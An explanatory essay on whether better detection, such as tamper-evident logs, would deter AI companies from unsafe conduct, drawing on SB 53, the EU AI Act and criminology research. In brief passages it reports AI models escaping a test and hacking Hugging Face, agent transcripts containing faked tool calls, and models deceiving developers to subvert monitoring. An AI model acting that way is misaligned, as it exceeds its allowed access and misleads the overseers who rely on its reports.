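# Does raising the chance of detection deter unsafe conduct by AI companies?

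## Deterrence, AI companies and the rules they face

Deterrence means preventing wrongdoing by threatening a consequence. Economists and criminologists have studied it for decades in crime, tax evasion, pollution and workplace safety, and many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on it. These proposals would have companies keep records of what they do with their AI systems and let outsiders check those records, on the assumption that companies will commit fewer violations if they expect outsiders to find them. Nobody has yet measured whether this works on an AI company, so the evidence for it has to come from other industries and from the short history of AI companies' behavior.

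Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue plans to release a new model in California on Monday. Its safety staff need three more weeks to finish testing whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and a competitor will probably release a similar model before then. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a company of this size to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time it releases the model. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The company can delay the release, release on Monday and falsely report that the tests are finished, or release on Monday and admit that they aren't, which may break a promise in its own published safety rules. If it waits, it loses three weeks of sales and perhaps its lead over the competitor.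 If it releases on Monday, it avoids those losses but risks a penalty later.

Gary Becker, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, gave the standard account of such choices in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In its simplest form, a violation pays when

B > p × S

where B is what the violator gains compared with complying, p is the probability that the violation leads to a consequence, and S is what that consequence costs the violator. Criminologists call p the certainty of punishment and S its severity. The product p × S is the expected penalty, and it counts lawsuits, lost business and lost reputation as well as fines. This version of the condition assumes a company that is neutral towards risk: it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million exactly like a sure loss of $1 million. For such a company, doubling the certainty has the same effect as doubling the severity.

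Certainty is more than detection, though. Detection probability is the chance that a given violation becomes known to someone able to act on it, and a good deal must still happen before the company pays anything. Say that the chance of detection is 0.5. An authority that knows of the violation pursues it 4 times in 10, proves the company liable in half of the cases it pursues, and obtains a penalty in 8 of 10 proven cases. Then

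p = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08.

Suppose the Monday release is worth $2 million to the company, and a penalty with everything that follows from it would cost $20 million. With p at 0.08, the expected penalty is $1.6 million, so the violation is profitable. If a new record-keeping rule makes detection certain, p doubles to 0.16, the expected penalty rises to $3.2 million, and waiting becomes cheaper. Better detection cannot raise the expected penalty any further, because 84 of every 100 detected violations still end without a penalty. If the early release were worth $4 million, the violation would therefore be profitable even with certain detection. The gain also depends on how many cases the authority can handle. If it has staff for only as many as before, doubling the number of detected violations halves the chance that each one leads to a case, and p stays at 0.08.

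A company can lose customers the day a newspaper reports that it skipped a test, even if no authority ever opens a case. Public detection alone may therefore be enough to impose that part of the expected penalty.

Researchers also distinguish general deterrence, the effect of a threat on everyone it covers, from specific deterrence, its effect on those already punished. The two differ little among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because there are few such companies and each watches what happens to the others. Their small number also means there are few penalties from which a company could estimate p, and each company bases its decision on its own estimate.

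### Unsafe conduct, lawful and unlawful

Unsafe conduct by an AI company is an act or omission that raises the risk of serious harm from an AI system, or that hides such a risk from people who could reduce it. For a developer, this includes skipping an evaluation (a test of what a model can do or tends to do), misreporting the result, keeping quiet about an incident, and breaking a published safety commitment. It also includes guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) so poorly that a thief could copy them. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own products or decisions. A bank may be acting unsafely if it lets a model refuse loans with no human review, as may an employer that screens applicants with a tool it never put through a required audit, or a hospital that lets note-taking software choose treatments, outside its permitted purpose. Some of this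 conduct is deliberate and some is careless. The threat of detection can reduce carelessness only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to look for its own mistakes.

Much unsafe conduct is legal, and a legal penalty can deter only what the law forbids. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025) lists four grounds for a penalty. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own "frontier AI framework". The company describes in that framework how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

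The list does not include releasing a dangerous model, and SB 53 does not specify what a company must promise in its framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, called it a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. The legality of the Monday release therefore depends largely on the company's own earlier commitments. If its framework commits it to finishing the biological tests before any release, releasing the model without them is a violation even if the company admits that they are unfinished. If the framework leaves the timing open, a release with an honest report that the tests are unfinished may well be lawful. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Penalizing companies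 for breaking their promises could therefore lead them to promise less.

The duty to report incidents leaves gaps too. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring counts even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that late amendments had narrowed some of these categories to events that cause harm.

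In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53, as narrowed, did not cover the episode (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had earlier opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 leaves all other legal duties in place, so conduct it doesn't cover may still be unlawful. But its penalties give a company no reason to prevent an event outside its definitions.

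### The rules in late 2026

New York and Illinois have laws similar to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies the same size thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by regulation. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three statutes, identifies SB 315 as the first American law to require yearly audits of large AI developers by an independent third party. The European Union's AI Act covers far more companies, including deployers, and ties its fines to turnover.

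| Rule | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Framework; risk-assessment summaries at release; summaries on internal use, normally quarterly, to the state; critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
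| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; ownership and contact statement every two years | Attorney General; state office for missing or false statements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, with yearly statements; redacted report of a yearly outside audit | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
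| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU; extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | Technical documentation; public summary of training data; serious incidents if the model has systemic risk | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of AI in listed uses or in regulated products | Entries in an EU database for many listed uses; serious incidents; documentation and logs to authorities on request | National market surveillance authorities; AI Office for some systems | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher for most companies | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (in products) |

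Older accounts give higher maximum penalties for the American laws. The Californian bill once set a maximum of $10 million, which legislators cut to $1 million before it passed. New York first set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, then reduced them to the present $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this reduction as part of a wider effort to match the Californian law. The European maximum rises with a company's worldwide turnover and is €300 million at a turnover of €10 billion. People disagree about whether any of these penalties is large enough to outweigh the gain from a violation.

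California's SB 53 forbids all frontier developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk and requires them to report critical incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. A company below the $500 million threshold that conceals an incident therefore breaks the law without risking a fine under it. For that company, S consists only of lawsuits on other grounds and lost customers.

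In Europe, the timing of fines matters as much as their size. Under the current wording of the AI Act's timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for their providers did not apply until a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Its preamble cites the late preparation of technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to supervise and assess the systems. The listed high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Until December 2027, an employer whose software rejects applicants with no human review breaches no high-risk duty under the AI Act, although data protection law may restrict the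 practice. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but enforcement can begin in practice only where a member state has set up its authority, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out.

SB 53 affects each step between a violation and a penalty. Detection depends mostly on reports from companies and their staff. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report violations or grave dangers, but legislators removed contractors from that protection. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty. A company is not liable for a false statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The penalty varies with the severity of the violation, up to the cap. Better records could help with detection and proof, but they would not give the Attorney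 General more lawyers to bring cases.

Publicity is limited as well. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the yearly report that its Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but they also allow the state to learn of an incident without the company's customers finding out, in which case the company faces no market penalty.

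*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's design as trusting companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification still lagged a year after the law passed, and Ziosi concluded that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. No law in the table explicitly requires a tamper-evident log, a record in which any later change or deletion leaves a trace.

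Proposals for such logs assume that a higher chance of detection would change the company's decision about Monday. There are four main views on whether it would. Many criminologists hold that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, so reliable detection would deter more than heavy fines. Others, closer to Becker, reply that detection matters only if the penalty hurts, and that a company will treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. Some students of regulation trace many violations to ignorance or poor organisation, and expect inspection and help to reduce them more than threats would. Sceptics of monitoring expect displacement, in which companies move their unsafe conduct to a time, place or form that nobody records.

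## What a tamper-evident log can show about an AI company

Suppose the company behind the Monday release has to log its tests and approvals. Its staff planned a biological test of 100 tasks, stopped after 40 and approved the release anyway. Three months later the Attorney General asks for the records, and someone at the company wants to change the second entry from 40 tasks to 100. In an ordinary database, an administrator can do that without leaving evidence. With a tamper-evident log, the administrator can still make the change, but an outsider can detect it.

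### Hashes, trees and signatures

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a fixed-length number called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function even the smallest change to the data gives a very different one. In a hash chain, the software computes each log entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built an open-source library that keeps such a chain for companies that adapt or deploy language models. The library uses SHA-256, a standard function that produces 256-bit hashes.

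A much weaker hash function makes the arithmetic simple enough to follow by hand. In this example, a number stands for each entry: 100 for the tasks planned, 40 for the tasks finished and 1 for the approval. Each hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the entry's number, is divided by 997. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Altered number | Recomputed hash |
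|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test begins (tasks planned) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2. Test stops (tasks finished) | 40 | 149 | 100 | 209 |
| 3. Release approved | 1 | 632 | 1 | 498 |

If the administrator changes only the 40, an auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 209 instead of the logged 149 and knows that somebody has altered the log. If the administrator also replaces 149 with 209 and 632 with 498, the log is consistent with itself, and the auditor can detect the forgery only by knowing from another source that the chain once ended in 632.

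The company therefore has to lodge a record of the log with an outside party. To keep that record short, the software gathers a batch of entries into a Merkle tree. It hashes the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single number, the root, is left. A hash without a partner is paired with itself. With the same rule as before (multiply the first number by 31, add the second, keep the remainder), 100 and 149 give 258, 632 paired with itself gives 284, and those results give a root of 306. The company signs the root with a secret key and sends it to the outside party, which can check the signature with the matching public key. Once the company has signed and lodged 306, it can no longer pass off the forged log, whose root is 869, as the original.

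With the toy function it still could, by choosing another number for entry 2. Because 1,037 is 40 plus 997, it gives the same hash as 40. Two inputs with the same hash are called a collision, and nobody has published one for SHA-256. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) shows why the security of the whole chain depends on collisions being hard to find. If two different logs of equal length end in the same hash, then at the last step where their entries or preceding hashes differ, two different inputs gave the same hash. Whoever made the logs has therefore found a collision. Kao shows that a forger's chance of success is at most n times the chance of finding a collision, where n is the number of entries.

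The tree also lets the company prove that one entry belongs to the batch without revealing the others. For entry 2, the company gives the auditor the entry and the numbers 100 and 284, from which the auditor can recompute 149, 258 and 306. In a batch of 100,000 entries, the path to the root has 17 steps. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that logs the decisions of a filter that screens requests to an AI system. Building and signing a tree for 100,000 entries took 97 milliseconds, and checking one entry against the root took about 4 microseconds.

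The less often the company lodges a root, the more of the log it can still change. If it lodges one every Sunday, it can rewrite Tuesday's entries on Thursday. It can also cut off the end of the log. If it removes entry 3, the remaining chain, which ends in 149, is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated it, but this is true only if the auditor knows from another source where the chain should end. A company could also keep two logs, and sign one for the regulator and another for its customers. Beshane lists such forks among the attacks that the prototype cannot detect by itself. The regulator and the customers would have to compare the roots they received, or use a common witness, an outside party that accepts only one root for each batch.

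### Missing and false entries

A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete, because the company may not have entered everything it should have. If staff never log the stopped test, or write 100 instead of 40 on the day itself, every hash and signature will still be correct. Kainan and Hershman (2026) write in *Agentic process evidence* that signatures establish neither that a record includes every relevant fact nor that its claims are true. Their admission carries some weight because both work for JFrog, which sells software for storing such records. Beshane's prototype likewise accepts whatever model name, user and time the calling software supplies. Outside investigators reconstructed much of OpenAI's July 2026 incident from the agents' transcripts, although roughly 7% of those they evaluated contained faked tool calls.

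Several partial remedies exist, and most take some of the recording out of the company's control. A cloud provider has its own records of how many chips a developer rented and for how long, and the developer cannot edit them. Those records could expose a training run missing from the developer's log, though they wouldn't necessarily reveal what the chips computed. If a developer owns its data centres, no cloud provider keeps such records. An independent recorder would then have to be built into the chips, and the regulator would have to trust the chips.

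Electricity bills offer another check on the log. A training run at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would keep 30,000 chips busy for about 96 days and use about 97 gigawatt-hours, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. A developer that left the run out of its log would find it hard to explain the gap between the log and the bill. Testing uses far less electricity. If the model needs 10¹² operations for each token (a word or part of a word), and the biological test has it write 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, the whole test takes 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the training run and too little for an electricity bill to show whether the company ran it.

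For small events, a rule can make a missing entry easy to notice. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a standard for high-risk systems might require an approval entry before any deployment entry. The public can see that a model is on sale, so an auditor who finds no approval or test result in the log knows that something is missing. Kainan and Hershman propose an automatic version for software written by AI agents. A signed statement lists the hash of each session in which an agent worked on the code, and a gate blocks the code's release if the statement is missing or a hash doesn't match. They describe the design but don't report any use of it. Such a gate would stop a forgetful engineer, but a chief executive who controls it can order somebody to switch it off.

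Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt for every request, and a customer who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching entry. This works for events that involve somebody outside the company, but internal tests usually don't.

Spot checks have to start from outside the log for the same reason, because a sample of logged entries cannot contain a missing one. An inspector might take test dates from staff calendars, or ask employees what they worked on, and then look for the entries. If the company failed to log a fraction f of its events and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one omission is

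1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 5% of events are missing from the log, 50 random checks have a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one event in 1,000 is missing, the chance falls to 5%. Spot checks are therefore likely to catch a company that logs carelessly or routinely evades the rule, but unlikely to catch one that hides a single test before one release.

### Which conduct leaves a trace

The table below assumes that a company must automatically log its training runs, tests, approvals and access rights, and submit a signed root every day. The last column shows where the trace comes from or why it is weak.

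| Conduct | Trace | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model without declaring it | Clear | Chip rental and electricity use |
| Releasing a model before staff approve it | Clear | The release is public and the approval carries a time |
| Giving an unauthorised person access to the weights | Clear within logged systems | Each login and change of permission creates an entry |
| Skipping a required test | Clear if the rules demand an entry before release | An auditor can see that the entry is missing |
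| Changing a test result afterwards | Clear once the company has lodged the root | The recomputed root differs |
| Keeping quiet about an incident | Clear if automatic monitoring recorded it; otherwise none | Staff can decline to write an entry by hand |
| Running a test too easy to reveal the danger | Weak | The log can hold the questions and settings, but an expert has to judge them |
| Understating a risk when approving a release | Weak | The log holds the approver's stated reason, which may differ from the real one |
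| Letting a model refuse loans with no human review | Clear | No reviewer appears beside the refusals |
| Approving a model's refusals without reading them | Weak | A reviewer appears, perhaps with a suspiciously short interval |
| Working on a system that nobody logs | None, unless it needs a great deal of computing | No software creates an entry |

The weak rows include much of what matters most about a frontier developer. Everyone can agree on whether a biological test ran on a given date, but the quality of the test depends on how difficult the questions were, how many attempts the model had, and how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the log state what the company tested, with which data, and what limitations it knew of when it signed off. Those details would help a later reviewer assess the test, but a company could still choose an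 easy test, describe it accurately, and have a log with nothing wrong in it.

The proposed log would reveal more about judgements of risk than an ordinary technical log because it also records three kinds of human decision: approvals, waivers of normal safeguards, and attestations (statements that, for example, an evaluation is complete). Each entry names the person responsible and gives a reason. Because SB 53 has a good-faith defence, a dispute may depend on what the company knew at the time. If the approver attested on Friday that the biological test was complete, but an entry from Thursday shows that 40 of 100 tasks had been completed, a claim of good faith becomes much harder to sustain. The log still contains no direct evidence of what the approver believed.

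A log could therefore matter more for proof than for detection. In the earlier example, where p was 0.08, the authority proved only half of the cases it pursued. Suppose that reliable records let it prove 9 in 10 and change nothing else. Then

p = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144,

which is almost as high as the 0.16 that certain detection achieved. If the log also makes detection certain, p rises to 0.288 and the expected penalty to $5.76 million, so even an early release worth $4 million no longer pays. This assumes that the authority can still pursue 4 cases in 10, and it applies only to conduct that leaves a clear trace.

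Deployers' logs also have gaps. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or nominal human oversight. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a hospital's note-taking assistant drafts follow-up plans for clinicians to check, and months later the hospital notices delayed follow-ups for abnormal test results. The hospital's log could show which version of the assistant was running and how often clinicians accepted a draft with hardly any edits, but not whether they had read the draft or whether the assistant caused the delays. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their log gives the order of events and that people still have to work out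 the causes.

### What the law requires companies to log

The EU AI Act contains the most explicit logging duties, but they require less than these proposals do. *Article 12* of the Act requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system reaches the market, and let the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems.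 Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or an outside party.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the wording). Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system and inform providers and authorities of risks and incidents (European Commission, *Article 26*). All three articles belong to the postponed high-risk rules, so none applies before December 2027.

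Six months is short for some harms. A rejected job applicant may need longer than that to learn that software made the decision, find a lawyer and bring a complaint. If the employer has lawfully deleted the log by then, it can't be used to prove a violation, however well it was protected against tampering. The words "under its control" matter too, because a hospital that rents an assistant running on the vendor's servers may control very few of the logs and have to rely on the vendor for the rest.

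The larger gap concerns developers. As Kainan and Hershman observe, these articles govern a high-risk system while it is in operation. They will soon require an employer, for example, to keep a record of each candidate its screening software rejects, and they also apply to banks' credit models and to the suppliers of both. They don't cover the training of a general-purpose model, the tests before its release or the decision to approve it, even if the developer also supplies a high-risk system. The Act does require technical documentation from general-purpose developers, and California's SB 53 also relies on published documents and reports. But a company can write a document after the event, whereas software creates an automatic log entry at the time. Neither law requires a developer to keep an automatic record of its tests before release.

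### Privacy, secrecy and speed

Logs of what users type into an AI system contain medical questions, business plans and other material that a regulator doesn't need to see. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the tamper-evident log, and keeping the full text in a separate store with stricter access. The company can then erase the text when data protection law requires it without breaking the chain, though the remaining hash only proves that some text once existed. Beshane warns that hashing offers little protection to a field with few possible values. If the field can only be "approved" or "refused", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. Logs can also be used to watch employees, so Ojewale and colleagues want the company to record every access to the logs.

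A developer can protect trade secrets in a similar way. It can give its customers or an auditor a signed reference to a log entry, with the model's version number and a few harmless details, and withhold the training data behind it. The auditor can then verify that the entry exists and hasn't changed, but would still need access to the developer's test to judge whether the test was any good.

How much logging slows a system depends on what the company logs. Beshane tested the prototype on a single computer. When it signed each entry but didn't wait for the disk to store it, it handled about 27,000 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for the disk each time, so that a crash could not erase the evidence, it handled about 240 requests a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Adding parallel workers didn't help, because the entries had to join the chain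 one at a time. At that rate one machine can safely record about 21 million entries a day. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would need many machines or would have to accept losing some entries. But the records that would reveal most about a frontier developer's conduct are those of its decisions about tests, access and releases, and it makes so few of these that the delay doesn't matter. For busy deployments, reading the log is likely to take more effort than writing it. Ojewale and colleagues expect millions of records, and auditors would need software to find the few that matter.

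All of these designs are at an early stage. Ojewale and colleagues call their library a proof of concept, and Beshane's prototype logged the decisions of one simple filter. Neither project measured whether companies behave differently once they keep such a log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that in future work "field experiments could test whether audit availability changes behavior". Such an experiment would be more feasible with companies that deploy AI than with frontier developers. A regulator could require logs from a random half of several hundred employers that use screening software and compare their conduct with that of the rest. There are too few frontier developers for such a comparison, and each would know what the others had to record.

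## The view that detection deters more than heavy penalties

The argument that logs would deter AI companies rests largely on research into street crime. The idea behind it goes back to at least 1764, when the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria wrote that "the certainty of punishment even if moderate will always make a stronger impression." The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed the evidence repeatedly since the 1970s, mostly agrees but makes a narrower claim. In *Deterrence*, a 2017 review, he concludes that the chance of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

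The view that detection deters more than heavy penalties goes further than Becker's condition, in which certainty and severity count equally for anyone neutral towards risk. For people who dislike risk, Becker's theory favours severity. A 10% chance of ten years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both average one year, but a risk-averse offender fears the first more, as Durlauf and Nagin explain in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (2009). The first is also cheaper for the state, which needs fewer police to catch one offender in ten than one in two. Since Becker's theory doesn't show that detection deters more, the case for that view has to come from data.

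### More police and longer sentences

The first studies, in the 1960s and 1970s, compared American states. They found less crime where prison was more certain, and no consistent relation between crime and the length of sentences. Durlauf and Nagin don't accept this as proof, partly because researchers measured certainty by dividing prison admissions by recorded crimes. Suppose two states each have 1,000 crimes and 100 admissions, but the police in one of them record only 800 of the crimes. That state appears to have both less crime and more certain punishment (12.5% against 10%), although the two are identical. Crime can also affect punishment, for example by filling the prisons, and the studies could not separate this from the effect of punishment on crime.

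Sudden changes in policing that are not a response to crime give better evidence. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire police force of occupied Denmark. Robbery and similar street crimes rose sharply at once, but fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is in sight, changed much less. Between March 2002 and July 2003, the American government raised its terror alert from yellow to orange four times. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok compared daily crime reports from the area around the National Mall in Washington and found significantly less crime during the orange alerts. The estimate that police presence rose by about half on those days is anecdotal, so it is hard to say how much crime each extra officer prevented.

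Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, where 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. They roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen "hot spots" among these, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. The fall was modest given twice the patrols, but random assignment makes it unlikely that something else caused it. Later results are mostly similar. Of the 25 tests of hot-spots policing that Nagin, Solow and Lum report in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (2015), 20 found significant reductions. The wider claim that police numbers affect crime is still disputed, and Blomberg, in *Police and Crime*, lists several studies with contrary findings.

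Longer sentences have deterred much less crime. Of the five studies of imprisonment that Nagin finds convincing, three found no deterrent effect. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for felons who committed gun crimes, with no apparent effect on gun homicides. David Lee and Justin McCrary followed offenders in Florida past their 18th birthday, when adult courts take over and punishment becomes more likely and harsher. They found a drop in offending too small to distinguish from chance. Randi Hjalmarsson found that when young American men became old enough for adult court, their estimate of their chance of being jailed for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points, but they reported no clear change in their own behaviour.

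The fourth study did find an effect. Under California's three-strikes law, people with two strikes faced 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with one strike. But the cost of imprisoning people for that long probably far exceeded the benefit. In the fifth study, people with unpaid fines faced the threat of a short but almost certain jail term, and many paid. Nagin infers that additional jail time deters less as sentences get longer, so a twentieth year adds little to the deterrent effect of the first weeks. The evidence against longer sentences therefore doesn't rule out that raising a very small penalty would deter.

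### Why being caught might matter most

Nearly all the evidence that certainty of punishment deters concerns the chance of being caught, the first of several probabilities that determine whether an offender is punished. Becker's model multiplies these probabilities, so a rise in the chance of conviction should deter as much as the same proportional rise in the chance of arrest. Nagin sees no reason to expect this in practice. People who are arrested may lose their job and the respect of their friends before any court convicts them, and these informal consequences may far outweigh the legal ones.

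The same can be worked out for the company with the Monday release, which faced a 0.5 chance of detection, a 0.16 chance that a detected violation would lead to a penalty, and a total cost of $20 million. Suppose it loses $5 million of that in business as soon as the public learns of the violation, and the other $15 million only if an authority penalises it. The expected cost is then

0.5 × ($5 million + 0.16 × $15 million) = $3.7 million.

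Making detection certain doubles the expected cost from $3.7 million to $7.4 million, while doubling the $15 million penalty raises it only to $4.9 million. Detection has a larger effect because it leads to both kinds of cost. It loses this advantage when the authority keeps the violation confidential, as California does with incident reports.

This narrower principle weakens the argument that logs deter violations by making them easier to prove. In the earlier example, better proof alone raised p almost as much as certain detection did. But according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's 2013 review, there is no evidence that deterrence grows with the likelihood of conviction. The effect may still exist, since few studies have isolated it. For now, research on crime gives little reason to expect deterrence from a log that only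 helps an authority prove violations it would have found anyway.

### Sentinels and apprehension agents

Police can raise the chance of being caught in two ways. An officer standing outside a shop discourages a thief who expects to be arrested on the way out and gain nothing. Nagin and colleagues call police in this role sentinels. When police investigate a theft that has already happened, they act as apprehension agents. An arrest can then deter only later thefts, by the same thief or by others who hear of it.

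Nagin finds strong evidence of deterrence only when police act as sentinels, whose presence discourages crime before it happens. The patrols in Minneapolis and Washington acted mainly as sentinels. Studies of faster response to emergency calls found no rise in arrests, probably because most victims call well after the offender has left. Better detective work also seems to make little difference, since police solve most cases by catching the offender at the scene or with the help of an eyewitness. For several types of crime, the share of cases that police solved stayed much the same from 1970 to 2007, despite advances in forensic science.

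That share is a poor measure of deterrence because it leaves out every crime that a sentinel prevented. Similarly, a regulator who finds few violations in companies' logs could not tell from that alone whether the companies are behaving well or the regulator is missing violations.

A log resembles an apprehension agent because outsiders read it after the fact. For example, the software might record that a biological test stopped after 40 tasks, the company might release the model anyway, and an outsider might read the entry three months later. A gate that blocks the release until the log contains a complete test result works more like a sentinel, as would an inspector who has to approve the release. If only sentinels deter, a log that outsiders read afterwards would change companies' conduct very little.

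However, the evidence on apprehension agents may be weak because faster response and better detective work hardly changed an offender's chance of being caught. The studies therefore could not show how offenders react when that chance rises. A better test needs a tool that identifies many more offenders after the crime.

### What DNA databases did

A DNA database can raise the chance of detection. Police take samples from people charged with or convicted of crimes, and a computer compares them with traces from crime scenes. This can lead police to a burglar nobody saw, though it does nothing to stop a burglary in progress.

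Doleac (2017), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, found that DNA databases in the United States deterred crime by the people in them. States added new categories of offender on fixed dates, so Doleac could compare men released from prison in the year before each change with those released in the year after. Across seven states, requiring a DNA sample reduced the share of serious violent offenders convicted again within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17%. For serious property offenders the reduction was 2.4 points, or 6%, but it halved and lost statistical significance once Doleac controlled for the month of release. Doleac estimated that preventing one serious offence cost under $600 with DNA profiling, about $7,600 with longer sentences and at least $26,300 with more police.

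Convictions are an awkward measure here, because a database both deters crimes and helps solve more of those that still happen, which hides part of the deterrent effect. In an early draft, Doleac (2012) had found that violent offenders in the databases were more likely to return to prison than similar offenders outside them, and suggested that better detection had outweighed deterrence. The change between versions is a reason to give more weight to a later Danish study that measured the two effects separately.

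In 2005, Denmark expanded its DNA database to include people charged with any offence with a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. Within five months, the share of charged offenders who had to give a sample rose from 4% to almost 40%. *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) compares men aged 18 to 30 charged before and after the change, using about 67,000 charges. Being added to the database reduced the chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%, from a baseline of 15.3%. After three years, the reduction was 4.7 points from a baseline of 37.5% and only marginally significant, perhaps because many of the men who were initially unregistered had by then been added after new charges.

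Anker and colleagues used the laboratory's delay to separate deterrence from detection. Processing a sample took up to about four weeks, so a database match could not explain a charge that police brought within three weeks of the crime. Convictions from these fast charges fell by 43% in the first year, which means the men were committing fewer crimes.

The study also estimated how strongly crime responds to detection. Over three years, registration prevented about 0.52 crimes per man from a baseline of 1.63, a fall of 32%. It raised the chance that police would identify the offender by 4.7 percentage points from a baseline of 39.9%, a rise of 12%. Dividing the 32% fall by the 12% rise gives an elasticity of −2.7, so crime falls by 2.7% when the chance of detection rises by 1%.

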